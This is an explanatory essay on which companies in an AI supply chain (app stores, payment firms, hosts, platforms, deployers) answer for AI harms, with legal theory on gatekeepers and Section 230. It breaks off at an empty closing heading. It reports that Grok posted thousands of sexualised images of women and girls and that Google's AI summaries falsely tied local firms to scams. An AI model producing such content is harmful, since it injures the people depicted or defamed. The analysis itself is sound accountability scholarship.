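# Who is responsible for harm from AI tools besides developers and governments: platforms, app stores, deployers, other intermediaries and outside auditors

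## The companies between an AI model and its users

An AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, images or decisions. Most people use one only through another product, such as a search engine, a phone app, a social network or a shop's help chat. Other companies host the model, list the app, carry its advertising and collect the money. Researchers call this arrangement an AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a network of organisations. One organisation is "upstream" of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work, and the recipient is "downstream".

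The companies between an AI developer and its users decide whether anyone can find an AI tool, install it, pay for it or see what it made. How much they should answer for when the tool misleads or injures someone depends first on what each company can see, what it can change and what it earns. These facts are quite different in the two cases that follow.

### A photograph turned into a fake nude

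A nudify app can turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude image. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) reviewed more than a hundred sources, including research papers, news investigations and state laws, and identified 11 kinds of technology that help people make, spread, find and sell such images.

In a typical chain, a developer might release an image model and let anyone download its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A hobbyist trains it further on sexual images and uploads the variant to a model-hosting site. An app maker builds a simple app around the variant, an app store lists the app, and a payment firm handles the subscription. A teenager uploads a classmate's picture to the app and posts the resulting image on a social platform. A search engine may have led him to the app and may lead others to the image.

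| Company | What it can see | What it can change | What it earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Its training data and its own tests, but not the copies other people run | Data and safeguards before release, very little afterwards | Often nothing from a free download |
| Model-hosting site | Model files, descriptions, sample images, download counts | What it hosts and how easily visitors find it | Paid accounts and computing services |
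| App maker | The photograph, the request and the result | Which requests the app refuses, and which model it uses | Subscriptions or a price per image |
| App store | The app, its listing, reviews and complaints | Admission, ranking, removal | A share of sales |
| Payment firm | The merchant's name, the amounts, the disputes | Whether the merchant can take payment through it | A fee on each transaction |
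| Social platform | The post, the account, users' reports | Removal, reach, suspension of accounts | Advertising and subscriptions |
| Search engine | The query and the pages in its index | Ranking, warnings, removal from results | Advertising |

Only the app maker sees both the photograph and the request, and its business depends on fulfilling such requests. Other companies see less. The payment firm sees a merchant and a run of small charges, but not the pictures. The social platform sees the picture but can't always tell from it whether the body is real or whether the person agreed. Ding and colleagues note that makers of nudify apps say they use generative AI without naming the model, so identifying the app doesn't reveal whose model it runs on.

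The table leaves out some firms that customers hardly notice. Ding and colleagues cite an audit by The Indicator, an investigative publication, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare supplied hosting or content delivery to 62 of 85 nudify websites and that Google's sign-in service worked on 53. Companies like these can do a lot to limit harm if their service is hard to replace. MrDeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes with over 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after a service provider permanently withdrew its service. Taking down a model seems to achieve less. When the hosting site Civitai banned models of real people that spring, users copied more than 5,000 of them to another host, Hugging Face.

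The Indicator put the nudify trade at a little over $36 million, and a card network or cloud provider would keep only part of that, a small sum for the largest companies involved. Profit is therefore probably not the main reason they serve these businesses. The cost of checking every customer seems a more likely explanation.

### A false answer about a local firm

AI Overviews are summaries that Google generates and shows with its search results. They falsely linked two local publishing firms to scams, according to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026). A Munich court held Google liable because it regarded the summaries as Google's own words, as Stanciuc reports in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (2026). Google is contesting the decision. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) treats the ruling as ground-breaking,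 partly because courts have decided few such cases so far.

A summary of this kind draws on other people's websites. A site's owner can see and correct its own page, and earns advertising or subscription money if a reader visits, but plays no part in writing the summary. The summary may be wrong even when the page is accurate. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentions a study that found claims in AI Overviews that the cited sources did not support.

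A model then condenses the pages into a few sentences. Its developer knows how it trained the model and how often the model errs in tests. It can retrain the model, but that is a clumsy way to remove one false sentence about one firm. If the developer rents the model to someone else's search engine, it earns a usage fee. The company that runs the search product earns money from advertising and has much finer control. It can see the query, the retrieved pages and the finished text, and it can replace the summary for that query with ordinary links. The reader sees a confidently worded paragraph with some links, and has little reason to open them if they are only deciding which of two firms to call.

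The firm is not part of this chain and may learn of the answer only when a customer mentions it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls someone in this position a "recipient", meaning a person or organisation that experiences what an AI does but had no part in producing it. The classmate in the photograph is also a recipient. Neither is likely to have a contract about the tool with the company that made it, so they probably can't demand an explanation or a correction under a contract.

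### Developers, deployers, intermediaries and platforms

A developer trains an AI model or builds the system around it. A deployer uses an AI system in its own service or work, like a bank with a chatbot or a city office that checks permit applications with AI. An intermediary carries, lists, hosts, advertises or takes payment for a tool or content that others made. A platform, such as a social network, shows content to the public and is normally an intermediary for its users' posts. The issue in Munich was whether a company is still an intermediary when its own AI writes the text.

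Other sources define these roles differently. The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and the organisation that uses a system a "deployer". Reed and colleagues call that organisation the "user" and reserve "deployer" for a firm that adapts a model for a particular purpose before the user gets it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) defines intermediaries as technical firms that label data, adjust models or monitor them, typically without direct contact with the public, so an app store may not count.

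One company can hold several roles. Cen and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a supplier of models and the operator of a chatbot. Google appears in at least five roles in the evidence on fake nudes that Ding and colleagues assembled: search engine, app store, payment service, sign-in service and developer of the Gemini models, which people have used to replace women's clothes with bikinis in photographs. The question of what Google knew has no single answer, because the staff who see the payments may never see the search queries.

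Most of the chain between the model and its users had one owner in the case of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to undress women and girls in photographs, and it posted thousands of sexualised images, many of them directly in replies. On 9 January 2026, X limited the chatbot's image function to paying subscribers. Ding and colleagues note that free users could still reach the same model through Grok's website and phone app, because one model can be available through many channels.

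How the roles divide also depends on how the product was built. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, distinguishes three arrangements: an organisation may build a system in-house, send requests to another company's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, or have a supplier build or adjust a system for it. With an API, the model usually stays on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can alter it after the sale. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, cite a well-known test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 became less accurate at identifying prime numbers, falling from 84% to 51% in three months. A product that relied on that skill would have become worse even if its deployer had changed nothing.

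### Four senses of "responsible"

People who ask who is responsible for an AI harm may be asking one of several questions. One is about moral responsibility, meaning who deserves blame regardless of what the law says. Another is about legal duty, meaning what the law requires a company to do, often before anyone is hurt. A third is about liability, meaning who owes the injured person money. Under product liability law, that is sometimes a company that did nothing blameworthy.

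Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, follow the public administration scholar Mark Bovens in treating accountability as a relationship between two parties. An actor explains its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, court or parliament, which considers the explanation and may impose consequences. Saying only that an actor is accountable is therefore incomplete. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) sets out the details needed, which are what the actor is accountable for, to whom and under which circumstances.

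The four answers differ in the photograph case. Most people would blame the teenager and the app maker, but the main federal duty on technology companies in the United States falls on platforms. The Take It Down Act requires them to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report, and puts no such duty on the app store or the payment firm. State laws mostly target individuals, and only five of the 63 that Ding and colleagues read explicitly target technology companies or their products. Who owes the classmate money is a separate question, and a judgment against a teenager may be worth very little. A private company can provide the forum for accountability. An app store, for example, can ask for an explanation and withdraw the app's listing if the answer is bad. Ding and colleagues cite a news report from April 2026 that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over sexualised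 deepfakes.

Contracts shift some kinds of responsibility more easily than others. Cobbe and colleagues observe that AI suppliers' standard terms disclaim legal responsibility for what happens when people use their services. Such a clause may change who pays, but it doesn't change who is to blame. It doesn't always change who has the legal duty either. In data protection cases, the EU's Court of Justice has consistently given more weight to who actually controlled the processing than to what the contract said.

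Compensation is also only one remedy. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish it from halting, correcting and preventing a harm. A firm described as a scam in search results may care more about getting the sentence removed this week than about receiving damages next year, and only the search company can remove it.

### How little each company sees of the rest

The best available data cover the business relationships around large AI developers rather than the number of companies behind an ordinary AI product. Cen and colleagues searched for news articles, press releases and company blogs about 36 large model developers, covering November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 documents. They found about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after cleaning the data and dropping those with fewer than three mentions. When only relationships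 that supply goods, services or access are counted, 852 organisations could be reached in two steps downstream from OpenAI. One such path runs from OpenAI through Microsoft's Azure cloud to the Chinese company ByteDance. Among companies, the best-connected tenth held about 80% of the relationships.

The map seems reliable for what it includes. In a hand check of 50 relationships, 45 were right in every detail, and four of the other five had sources that nobody could check. Its omissions are a bigger problem. It leaves out private deals, about 80% of its relationships appeared in only one document, and the search began from the biggest developers, so it would mostly miss a nudify app and its suppliers.

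Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference AI system from 48 open-source projects and found that it depended on 11,508 packages, most of which the projects did not list as direct dependencies. With so many packages involved, probably no deployer has personally inspected everything its product runs on. The count does not measure how many companies a deployer relies on.

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can know about the others in its chain. A company can generally know whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but it may know nothing beyond that. Contracts explain much of this. A deployer signs standard terms with its supplier, reads whatever documents the supplier provides and pays for its requests. It has no agreement with the firm that labelled the supplier's training data, and no right to ask that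 firm anything. The supplier typically makes few checks on who its customers are or what they intend. The chain can also change between requests, because one service's output may determine which service receives the data next.

System prompts are standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user's words. Several companies in a chain may each add one, and *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each can see only its own. If a shop's chatbot starts giving odd advice, the cause may be another company's instruction that the shop cannot read.

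Asking the supplier for information doesn't necessarily help. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US public agencies, has AI vendors fill in a standard fact sheet, and *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) scored 39 of the completed sheets. Twenty-two received the lowest mark on training data, and 21 contained no performance results. In interviews, vendors described limits on both their ability and their willingness to disclose. But the sheets were voluntary and public, and many vendors treated them as a chance to sell, so they probably left some information out for marketing reasons.

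Full disclosure would not reveal every risk either. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a risk stays hidden from the organisation that finally uses an AI system: a supplier keeps it confidential, the supplier never noticed it, or it arises only when several companies' components work together. In the last case, the risk would be missing from the documents even if every company published all it knew. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) makes the related point that the parts of an AI system often blend, which makes them hard to examine one at a time.

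The accountability horizon describes how these chains tend to work, and nobody has measured its distance across companies. It is also a weaker excuse than it first appears, because although some information is out of a company's sight, there is other information the company has never looked for. The Indicator's reporters, working from outside, identified the large companies that served 85 nudify sites, and Amazon and Cloudflare were surely no worse placed to find out.

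Cobbe and colleagues suggest that suppliers could ask new customers who they are and what they plan to do, as banks do, and could monitor their services for misuse. They estimate that these measures would let a supplier see only one or two steps further along the supply chain. Brown adds that a deployer that spots a fault needs a way to report it to the supplier best placed to fix it.

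## How to decide which company should answer

Several companies could usually have prevented a given AI harm, and each can truthfully say that the others could have prevented it too. Philosophers, economists and lawyers studied cases like this long before generative AI, mostly with government departments, accidents and financial fraud in mind. Some of their principles are for deciding who deserves blame, and others are for deciding who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which may be a different company.

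### Blame when many companies contribute

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the basic difficulty "the problem of many hands". In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) observed that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or by blaming everyone together. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to judge each person by what they caused and chose.

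In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that people are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson was writing about individuals inside organisations, but the same tests work reasonably well for companies in a supply chain.

An act is usually considered a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Under that test, a cloud company that serves a nudify site does not cause the harm if the site would otherwise have moved to another host. The site might have done so, since thousands of models that Civitai banned soon reappeared on Hugging Face. Thompson objects that every host could give the same excuse, and then nobody would be responsible for something they were all willing to do. Thompson therefore also counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had nobody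 else been ready to do the same. The cloud company is a cause under Thompson's broader test, but that doesn't settle how large its share of the blame is.

Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. In Thompson's view, an executive who didn't foresee a subordinate's particular mistake is not excused if mistakes of that kind were probable. By the same reasoning, an app store that didn't know a particular teenager would use an app to harm a classmate is not excused if it listed the app with a description that made such use likely.

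The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996 and described three further barriers to accountability. Developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and software companies disclaim liability for products they own. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* reconsiders these barriers for machine learning. Nissenbaum followed the philosopher Joel Feinberg in holding that blame requires both causation and fault. It is hard to tell who caused a harm when many people contributed to it, and treating bugs as unavoidable obscures the fact that someone may have been at fault. A search company that calls a false summary a "hallucination" probably benefits from the same effect.

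Thompson concedes that the harm from a large failure can exceed anything that the people involved could reasonably answer for, even after everyone has accepted a share of the blame. Thompson proposes appointing overseers in advance to find and correct flaws in how an organisation works, so that it is clear whom to blame if they don't. Overseers need to be independent and also to know the organisation well, but these requirements conflict because much of the useful knowledge comes from friends on the inside. A company's board can appoint an overseer for that company, but nobody runs a whole AI supply chain, so a law or a set of contracts would have to create the position there.

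Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. One example might be a support worker who has to approve hundreds of chatbot replies an hour. According to an essay on AIhub, a website about AI research, such workers also quietly correct most errors before any damage is done, and the AI gets the credit for being reliable.

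A legal system that pursues only the teenager who uploaded the photograph shields the companies that made the harm easy from responsibility. A moral crumple zone has a similar effect, although the teenager isn't in one, because he chose to do the harm.

### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. On this view, liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm for the least money, whether or not it did anything wrong.

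*Payment Intermediaries & Online Liability* (MacCarthy, 2010) describes how other scholars have extended this idea to the internet. The legal scholars Ronald Mann and Seth Belzley called intermediaries the least-cost avoiders because they are well placed to monitor their own systems, and so can find wrongdoers online more easily than governments can. ICLE, a US law-and-economics research centre, uses similar reasoning to recommend that platforms owe a duty of care over what their users post.

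In the photograph case, though, the company that could most easily prevent the harm is almost certainly the app maker, which could refuse the request with almost no technical effort. It is also the company least likely to do so, and it may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay a judgment. In practice, we usually have to decide which of the other companies should act.

The Hand formula is a standard way to decide whether one company has taken enough care. It is named after Learned Hand, an American judge who stated it in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A company should take a precaution if

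B < P × L

where B is the burden (the cost) of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the risk, P is the amount by which the probability falls. A company that skips a precaution costing less than P × L is negligent.

The following example uses invented figures. Suppose that people make 10,000 abusive images a month with an AI tool and that each image does $500 of harm, for a total of $5 million a month. The developer can add a filter, the app store can check apps more carefully, and the platform can look for abusive images and remove them. The table adds these measures in that order.

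| Measure | Monthly cost | Images that reach it | Images it stops | Harm prevented | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's filter (stops 60%) | $1.0m | 10,000 | 6,000 | $3.0m | $2.0m |
| App store's check (stops 30%) | $0.2m | 4,000 | 1,200 | $0.6m | $0.4m |
| Platform's removal (stops 40%) | $0.8m | 2,800 | 1,120 | $0.56m | −$0.24m |

The filter and the app store's check are worth their cost, but platform removal is not, because the platform would spend $0.8 million to prevent $0.56 million of harm.

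Now suppose that nobody can reach the developer, perhaps because it published the model's weights and then disbanded. All 10,000 images reach the app store's check, which stops 3,000. The platform receives the other 7,000 and removes 2,800, which prevents $1.4 million of harm at the same cost of $0.8 million. Removal now has a net benefit of $0.6 million a month, although nothing about the platform has changed. With these figures, removal breaks even when 4,000 abusive images a month reach the platform.

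If each company acts alone, the app store's check costs the least per image stopped, at about $67, against $167 for the filter and $200 for platform removal. But a law that put the whole duty on the app store would gain only $1.3 million, while one that put it on the developer would gain $2 million. The company that can stop each image most cheaply may not be able to stop enough of the harm. The best combination is the filter with the app store's check, which gains $2.4 million.

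The other result is that companies can duplicate each other's efforts. If the platform ignores what the others do, it will calculate that removal can stop 4,000 images and prevent $2 million of harm, so removal looks like a good investment. The companies could each apply the Hand formula correctly to their own situation and still spend too much in total.

The example overstates what platforms can achieve, because it assumes that removal undoes the full $500 of harm. Classmates may have seen and saved the picture before the platform took it down. It is also uncomfortable to price a child's humiliation at $500, and a legislature may reasonably require removal without doing this calculation. The Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal duty, for example, applies whether or not removing an image is worth the cost.

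### When an intermediary should act as gatekeeper

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise a party that neither commits misconduct nor mainly profits from it, but could stop it. The article defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes its four conditions for imposing such a duty, which are roughly as follows:

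- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer would deter it.
- Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or too weak.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives they have.
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs that gatekeeping places on innocent third parties.

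An app store that lists nudify apps seems to meet the deterrence condition, since the makers are hard to find and many users are teenagers with no money. It probably meets the incentives condition too. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (2025) argues that the economics of platform liability needs updating to account for harms that reach beyond the platform. The classmate in the photograph suffers this kind of harm. She may never have used the app store, so it doesn't lose her as a customer when an app it lists harms her.

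The most doubtful condition is reliable prevention. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, explains that when misconduct is intentional, whether gatekeeping works depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can get around honest gatekeepers. A nudify service that loses its app listing can continue as a website, so a duty on an app store would probably achieve less than a duty on the kind of supplier whose withdrawal closed MrDeepFakes.

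How much work detection takes depends on the tool. By searching its own listings, an app store can easily find apps advertised as able to undress people. Judging a general image editor that refuses most but not all sexual requests is much harder, because the store would have to test it repeatedly.

Kraakman's distinction between kinds of gatekeeper, which Zittrain summarises, helps to decide which company should answer. Whistleblowers report misconduct to the authorities, bouncers turn away customers who fail a simple test, and chaperones have a continuing relationship through which they can monitor and influence a client. App stores and payment firms are mostly equipped to be bouncers. A developer that runs its model on its own computers for paying customers could be a chaperone. Zittrain observes that policing defamation requires something like a chaperone, since the intermediary must judge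 whether statements are true. A false sentence about a local firm would be just as hard for a bouncer to catch. The theory fits Google's summaries poorly anyway, because Google is correcting text that its own product generated, not withholding a service from some other wrongdoer.

A badly designed duty can make a gatekeeper monitor less carefully. Kraakman describes research by Jennifer Arlen on firms that are strictly liable for their employees' misconduct, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Monitoring helps such a firm prevent misconduct, but it also produces evidence against the firm if misconduct happens anyway. If the second effect is large enough, the firm may prefer not to monitor.

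In 1991 a US court treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor, like a bookshop, that had no reason to know about a defamatory newsletter in its library. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it screened its message boards, which made it more responsible for what remained there. Zittrain notes that the CompuServe court wrongly believed the company couldn't screen uploads. Other services could easily have concluded from these rulings that it was safer not to screen, although Congress overrode the Prodigy decision by statute in 1996.

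Kraakman suggests solving this with a negligence rule, under which a firm is liable only if it failed to take reasonable steps to monitor. An app store that checked its listings properly but missed one well-disguised harmful app would then owe nothing. But a firm that has met the standard no longer pays for the harm that remains, so it has little reason to do less of the risky business.

Another approach is to require gatekeepers to act earlier. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal, designed for financial transactions, in which gatekeepers would pass information to a designated regulator at a low threshold of concern. This would make a "head-in-the-sand" strategy less useful and leave less time for loyalty to a client to interfere. It might suit the nudify trade quite well, because a payment firm sees suspicious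 charges and a sign-in service sees a suspicious website, but nobody is currently responsible for combining this information.

### Lawful images removed by mistake

The worked example has so far left out innocent third parties. In the case without the developer, platform removal gained $0.6 million a month. But the platform's system might also remove 2,000 lawful images a month by mistake, such as beach photographs, medical pictures and nude portraits that adults posted of themselves. If each mistake cost the people affected $300, the total would be $0.6 million a month, and removal would gain nothing.

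The larger worry is that the platform doesn't pay this cost. With the same figures, removing a doubtful image does more good than harm only if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being abusive. At 37.5%, the expected harm of leaving it up (0.375 × $500) equals the expected harm of wrongly removing it (0.625 × $300). But suppose the platform must pay $500 for each abusive image it leaves up, pays nothing for a mistaken removal and earns $1 from each image it leaves up. It would save money by removing any image with more than a 1 in 500 chance of being abusive.

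Civil liberties groups have made this over-removal objection for many years. *Shielding the Messengers* (2012), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that the threat of liability makes intermediaries less willing to host other people's material, and that duties to filter or block have the same effect. Zittrain cites an argument by Assaf Hamdani that strict liability for online gatekeepers would deter too much. A stricter rule can also change a platform's prices, terms, business model and investment, as *The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022) describes.

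Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objects that Kraakman's approach treats the people subject to a gatekeeper's control mainly as possible wrongdoers and pays little attention to their rights. Laidlaw would give gatekeepers more responsibility the more they control participation in democratic life, so a large search engine would have more than someone who moderates comments on a family blog. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, is more favourable to using large firms as enforcers. Regulators already require some of these firms to reserve the right to inspect the businesses they deal with and to punish violations, which Van Loo considers promising for agencies with few resources. But Van Loo also warns that a poor design would give firms broad authority with no accountability.

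The over-removal objection seems strong for individual images and fairly weak for nudify apps. A system that scans millions of posts will make many mistakes even if its error rate is low, and whether a picture is lawful often depends on consent, which the platform can't see. Removing an app whose only function is to undress people in photographs would block few lawful uses. Platforms also over-remove partly because the penalties are one-sided. A platform that had to hear appeals quickly, or pay for careless removals, would have a reason to set its threshold nearer to 37.5%.

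### Duties according to role

Many current policy proposals combine these ideas into a rule that responsibility should follow knowledge and control. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, takes this approach in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024). It concludes that developers should be accountable because they make critical early decisions and have privileged knowledge, and that deployers should be accountable too because an AI system's effects depend on where and how someone uses it. It also says that developers should tell deployers the intended uses, and deployers should report back what actually happened.

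*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, from the software industry trade association BSA, divides the work more sharply. It adds a third role between developers and deployers, the integrator, which puts someone else's model into its own application, and it gives each role duties that match what such a company knows. BSA argues that a duty protects people only if the company that has it can carry it out. A developer cannot supervise a bank's loan decisions, and a law requiring it to do so would mainly produce paperwork. BSA also points to privacy law, which has long distinguished between controllers, which decide why to process personal data, and processors, which handle the data for them.

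This is a sensible objection to giving every company identical duties, but the scheme has serious weaknesses. It includes no role for app stores, payment firms, advertising networks or social platforms. This omission may be natural for an association focused on business software, but a legislature that copied the scheme would leave out most of the companies in the photograph case.

Companies can also arrange their business to fall outside a legal definition. Martin (2021), in *A Gatekeeper Approach to Product Liability for Amazon*, describes how Amazon avoided strict liability for other merchants' defective goods because its business model kept it from counting as a "seller" or "distributor". Martin thinks the debate has focused too much on whether Amazon fits those terms. An AI company could similarly call itself an integrator in one contract and only a host in another.

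If a company's duties depend on what it already knows, it has a reason not to ask its customers questions. It would be better to base those duties on what the company could find out at reasonable cost, as Kraakman's condition on detection does.

Finally, dividing duties among companies lets each one blame another. BSA considers deployers generally best placed to review outputs and handle complaints, and the Center for Data Innovation, in a comment that NTIA quotes, wanted regulators to focus on the businesses that use algorithms rather than on developers. A deployer can answer, perhaps truthfully, that it never saw the training data and can't change the model, and the fault may still go uncorrected.

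The same problem arises in financial law. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article about the professionals who check securities offerings, notes that one gatekeeper's ability to deter fraud can depend on what the others do. Splitting the work among them leaves gaps, so the article compares them to people who jointly cause an injury and suggests reforms that would make them cooperate.

Some overlap between duties may therefore be worth paying for. In the worked example, not counting mistaken removals, platform removal wastes $0.24 million in a month when the developer's filter works and gains $0.6 million in a month when it fails completely. If the platform has to commit in advance, removal is worthwhile when the filter fails completely in more than two months out of seven. Lawmakers who have seen users get around developers' safeguards might require the overlap, while those who trust the safeguards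 would not.

### Responsibility by layers of intention

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, published on 30 October, takes a different approach and traces responsibility through the human choices that shaped an AI system. There are five layers:

- someone chooses the objective that the system will optimise;
- a developer selects the data and trains the model;
- a deployer decides on the audience, instructions and safeguards;
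- a user writes the prompt;
- the people who run or use the system watch for harm afterwards and respond to it.

For each party, a court would consider whether the choice in question was attributable to that party, whether the choice caused foreseeable harm, and how much of the responsibility the party should bear.

Each party's share of responsibility depends on how specific its intention was. Hilbert compares a language model to a die. The maker of a die with the same number on every face knows what it will roll. The maker of an ordinary die can't predict a roll but chose the range of results and can warn people about the bad ones. An AI developer likewise can't predict a particular sentence, but it chose the process that makes some kinds of sentences likely. It is therefore less responsible for the exact words but still bears responsibility for a known type of harm. In another of Hilbert's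 examples, most responsibility moves to the company that built a chat interface. A user asks about a school shooting, then searches for a high school's map and nearby gun shops, and the interface doesn't connect the requests because its designer cut the memory between them.

The proposal works well for Grok, where most of the layers had one owner. It also gives a plausible ranking for part of the nudify chain, because the hobbyist who trained a model on sexual images and the app maker who sold the result had much more specific intentions than the original developer.

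This approach is less useful for intermediaries, because intention is a good guide to blame but a poor one to who can most easily prevent the next case. A payment firm, for example, hardly has an intention about any image and has no clear place among the five layers, so its share of responsibility would presumably be small. Yet it may be able to end the business in a day.

Hilbert, who has testified as an expert in litigation about social media algorithms and AI, believes that existing law can handle most cases but acknowledges four gaps. Each company's share of responsibility is hard to prove, as is fault inside an opaque model. Some harms appear only after deployment, and lawsuits take years. To divide responsibility, Hilbert suggests borrowing from US environmental law, under which each polluter must pay for its part of a clean-up and must prove any claim that it owes less. Product law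 has its own rules for dividing liability among companies.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, are much less confident in existing law. They write about AI agents, systems that choose and take actions without a human approving each one. They argue that when agents from several organisations act together, courts are too slow and the evidence is too scattered to establish whose agent did what and on whose authority. They propose a public registry that would tie every agent to a legally responsible person, with machine-readable rules that software checks before each act.

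But they agree with Hilbert on the main principle. If the kind of harm was foreseeable, a deployer cannot escape responsibility by showing that the agent's exact behaviour was unpredictable. They also weigh the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm, much as Hand did. They disagree with Hilbert mostly about proof. Hilbert assumes that a court can usually trace the chain of choices. That seems optimistic in supply chains where companies can see only a step or two beyond their own partners, without new duties to keep and share records.

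## When an AI answer is the platform's own speech

American and European law both hold a company less responsible for other people's words that it carries than for its own. If a newspaper falsely accuses a builder of fraud on its website, the newspaper is liable for the accusation, but a search engine that links to the article usually isn't. This distinction was fairly easy to apply when search engines only listed other people's pages, but it is harder to apply when the search company's AI writes a paragraph about those pages.

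### Section 230

The main American rule is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, with which Congress overrode the Prodigy decision in 1996. Its central provision bars courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied.

When a defendant in a defamation case invokes Section 230, the court first checks that the defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service". That definition covers search engines and social networks, and probably chatbots. The court then asks whether the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, which a defamation claim does. Finally, it asks who supplied the information, and the answer decides most of the difficult cases.

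Section 230 counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a content provider, so a website can lose its protection even if a user typed most of the words. Read literally, this definition would cover almost every website, since ranking or formatting a post could count as developing it. In the *Roommates* case of 2008, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a service develops content only if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com made people state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then used the answers to filter housing listings. The court held that Section 230 protected the site's open comment box, where users wrote what they liked, but not the required questions and filters, which were themselves the alleged discrimination.

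Another federal appeals court decided in 1997, in *Zeran v. America Online*, that a service keeps the protection even after a complaint informs it that a post is defamatory. The statute has exceptions, including for federal crimes and intellectual property, but none for defamation.

### The EU hosting safe harbour

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) protects a host from liability for information its users store with it, but only while the host doesn't know the information is illegal. Once it knows, it must quickly remove the information or block access to it. A host can also lose protection against claims for damages if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Another article bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store.

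A company's own text falls outside this safe harbour because no user supplied it. Courts can also still order a host to stop an infringement, so the safe harbour protects hosts more from damages than from injunctions. ChatGPT's designation as a search engine under the DSA imposes other duties but doesn't determine who is liable for a false statement.

Search engines don't fit this rule well, since website owners don't usually ask them to store anything. German courts reached a similar result through their own case law. The Federal Court of Justice held in 2018 that a search engine has to act only after a specific notice of an obvious violation. It reasoned that nobody could expect search engines to check the whole web in advance, and that people could hardly use the internet without them.

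### Links, extracts and summaries

Suppose that a blog falsely accuses a builder of taking deposits and disappearing. A search page might present the accusation in several ways.

| What the search page shows | Position under Section 230 | Position in Germany |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A link to the blog | Protection, even after a complaint | Liability only after notice of an obvious violation |
| A quoted extract | Protection in most cases | Generally the same as for a link |
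| A generated summary that repeats the blog's accusation accurately | Unsettled, with a fair argument for protection | Unsettled |
| A generated summary with an accusation that no source makes | Probably no protection | The operator's own statement, according to the Munich court |

Extracts can mislead too. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a Google extract showed a man's name right after the words "indecency with a child". The phrase came from a different case, which was next to his in a list of court decisions. A federal appeals court ruled for Google in 2016 because every word came from someone else's page and automatic trimming did not make Google the author.

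A generated summary is harder to defend in this way. If it repeats the blog's accusation accurately, Google can argue that the blogger supplied the unlawful content and the AI only rephrased it. But if the AI confuses the builder with another firm, Google's system has introduced the error that makes the text defamatory, which looks like a material contribution under the *Roommates* test. American courts have not settled the question.

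### What the Munich court decided

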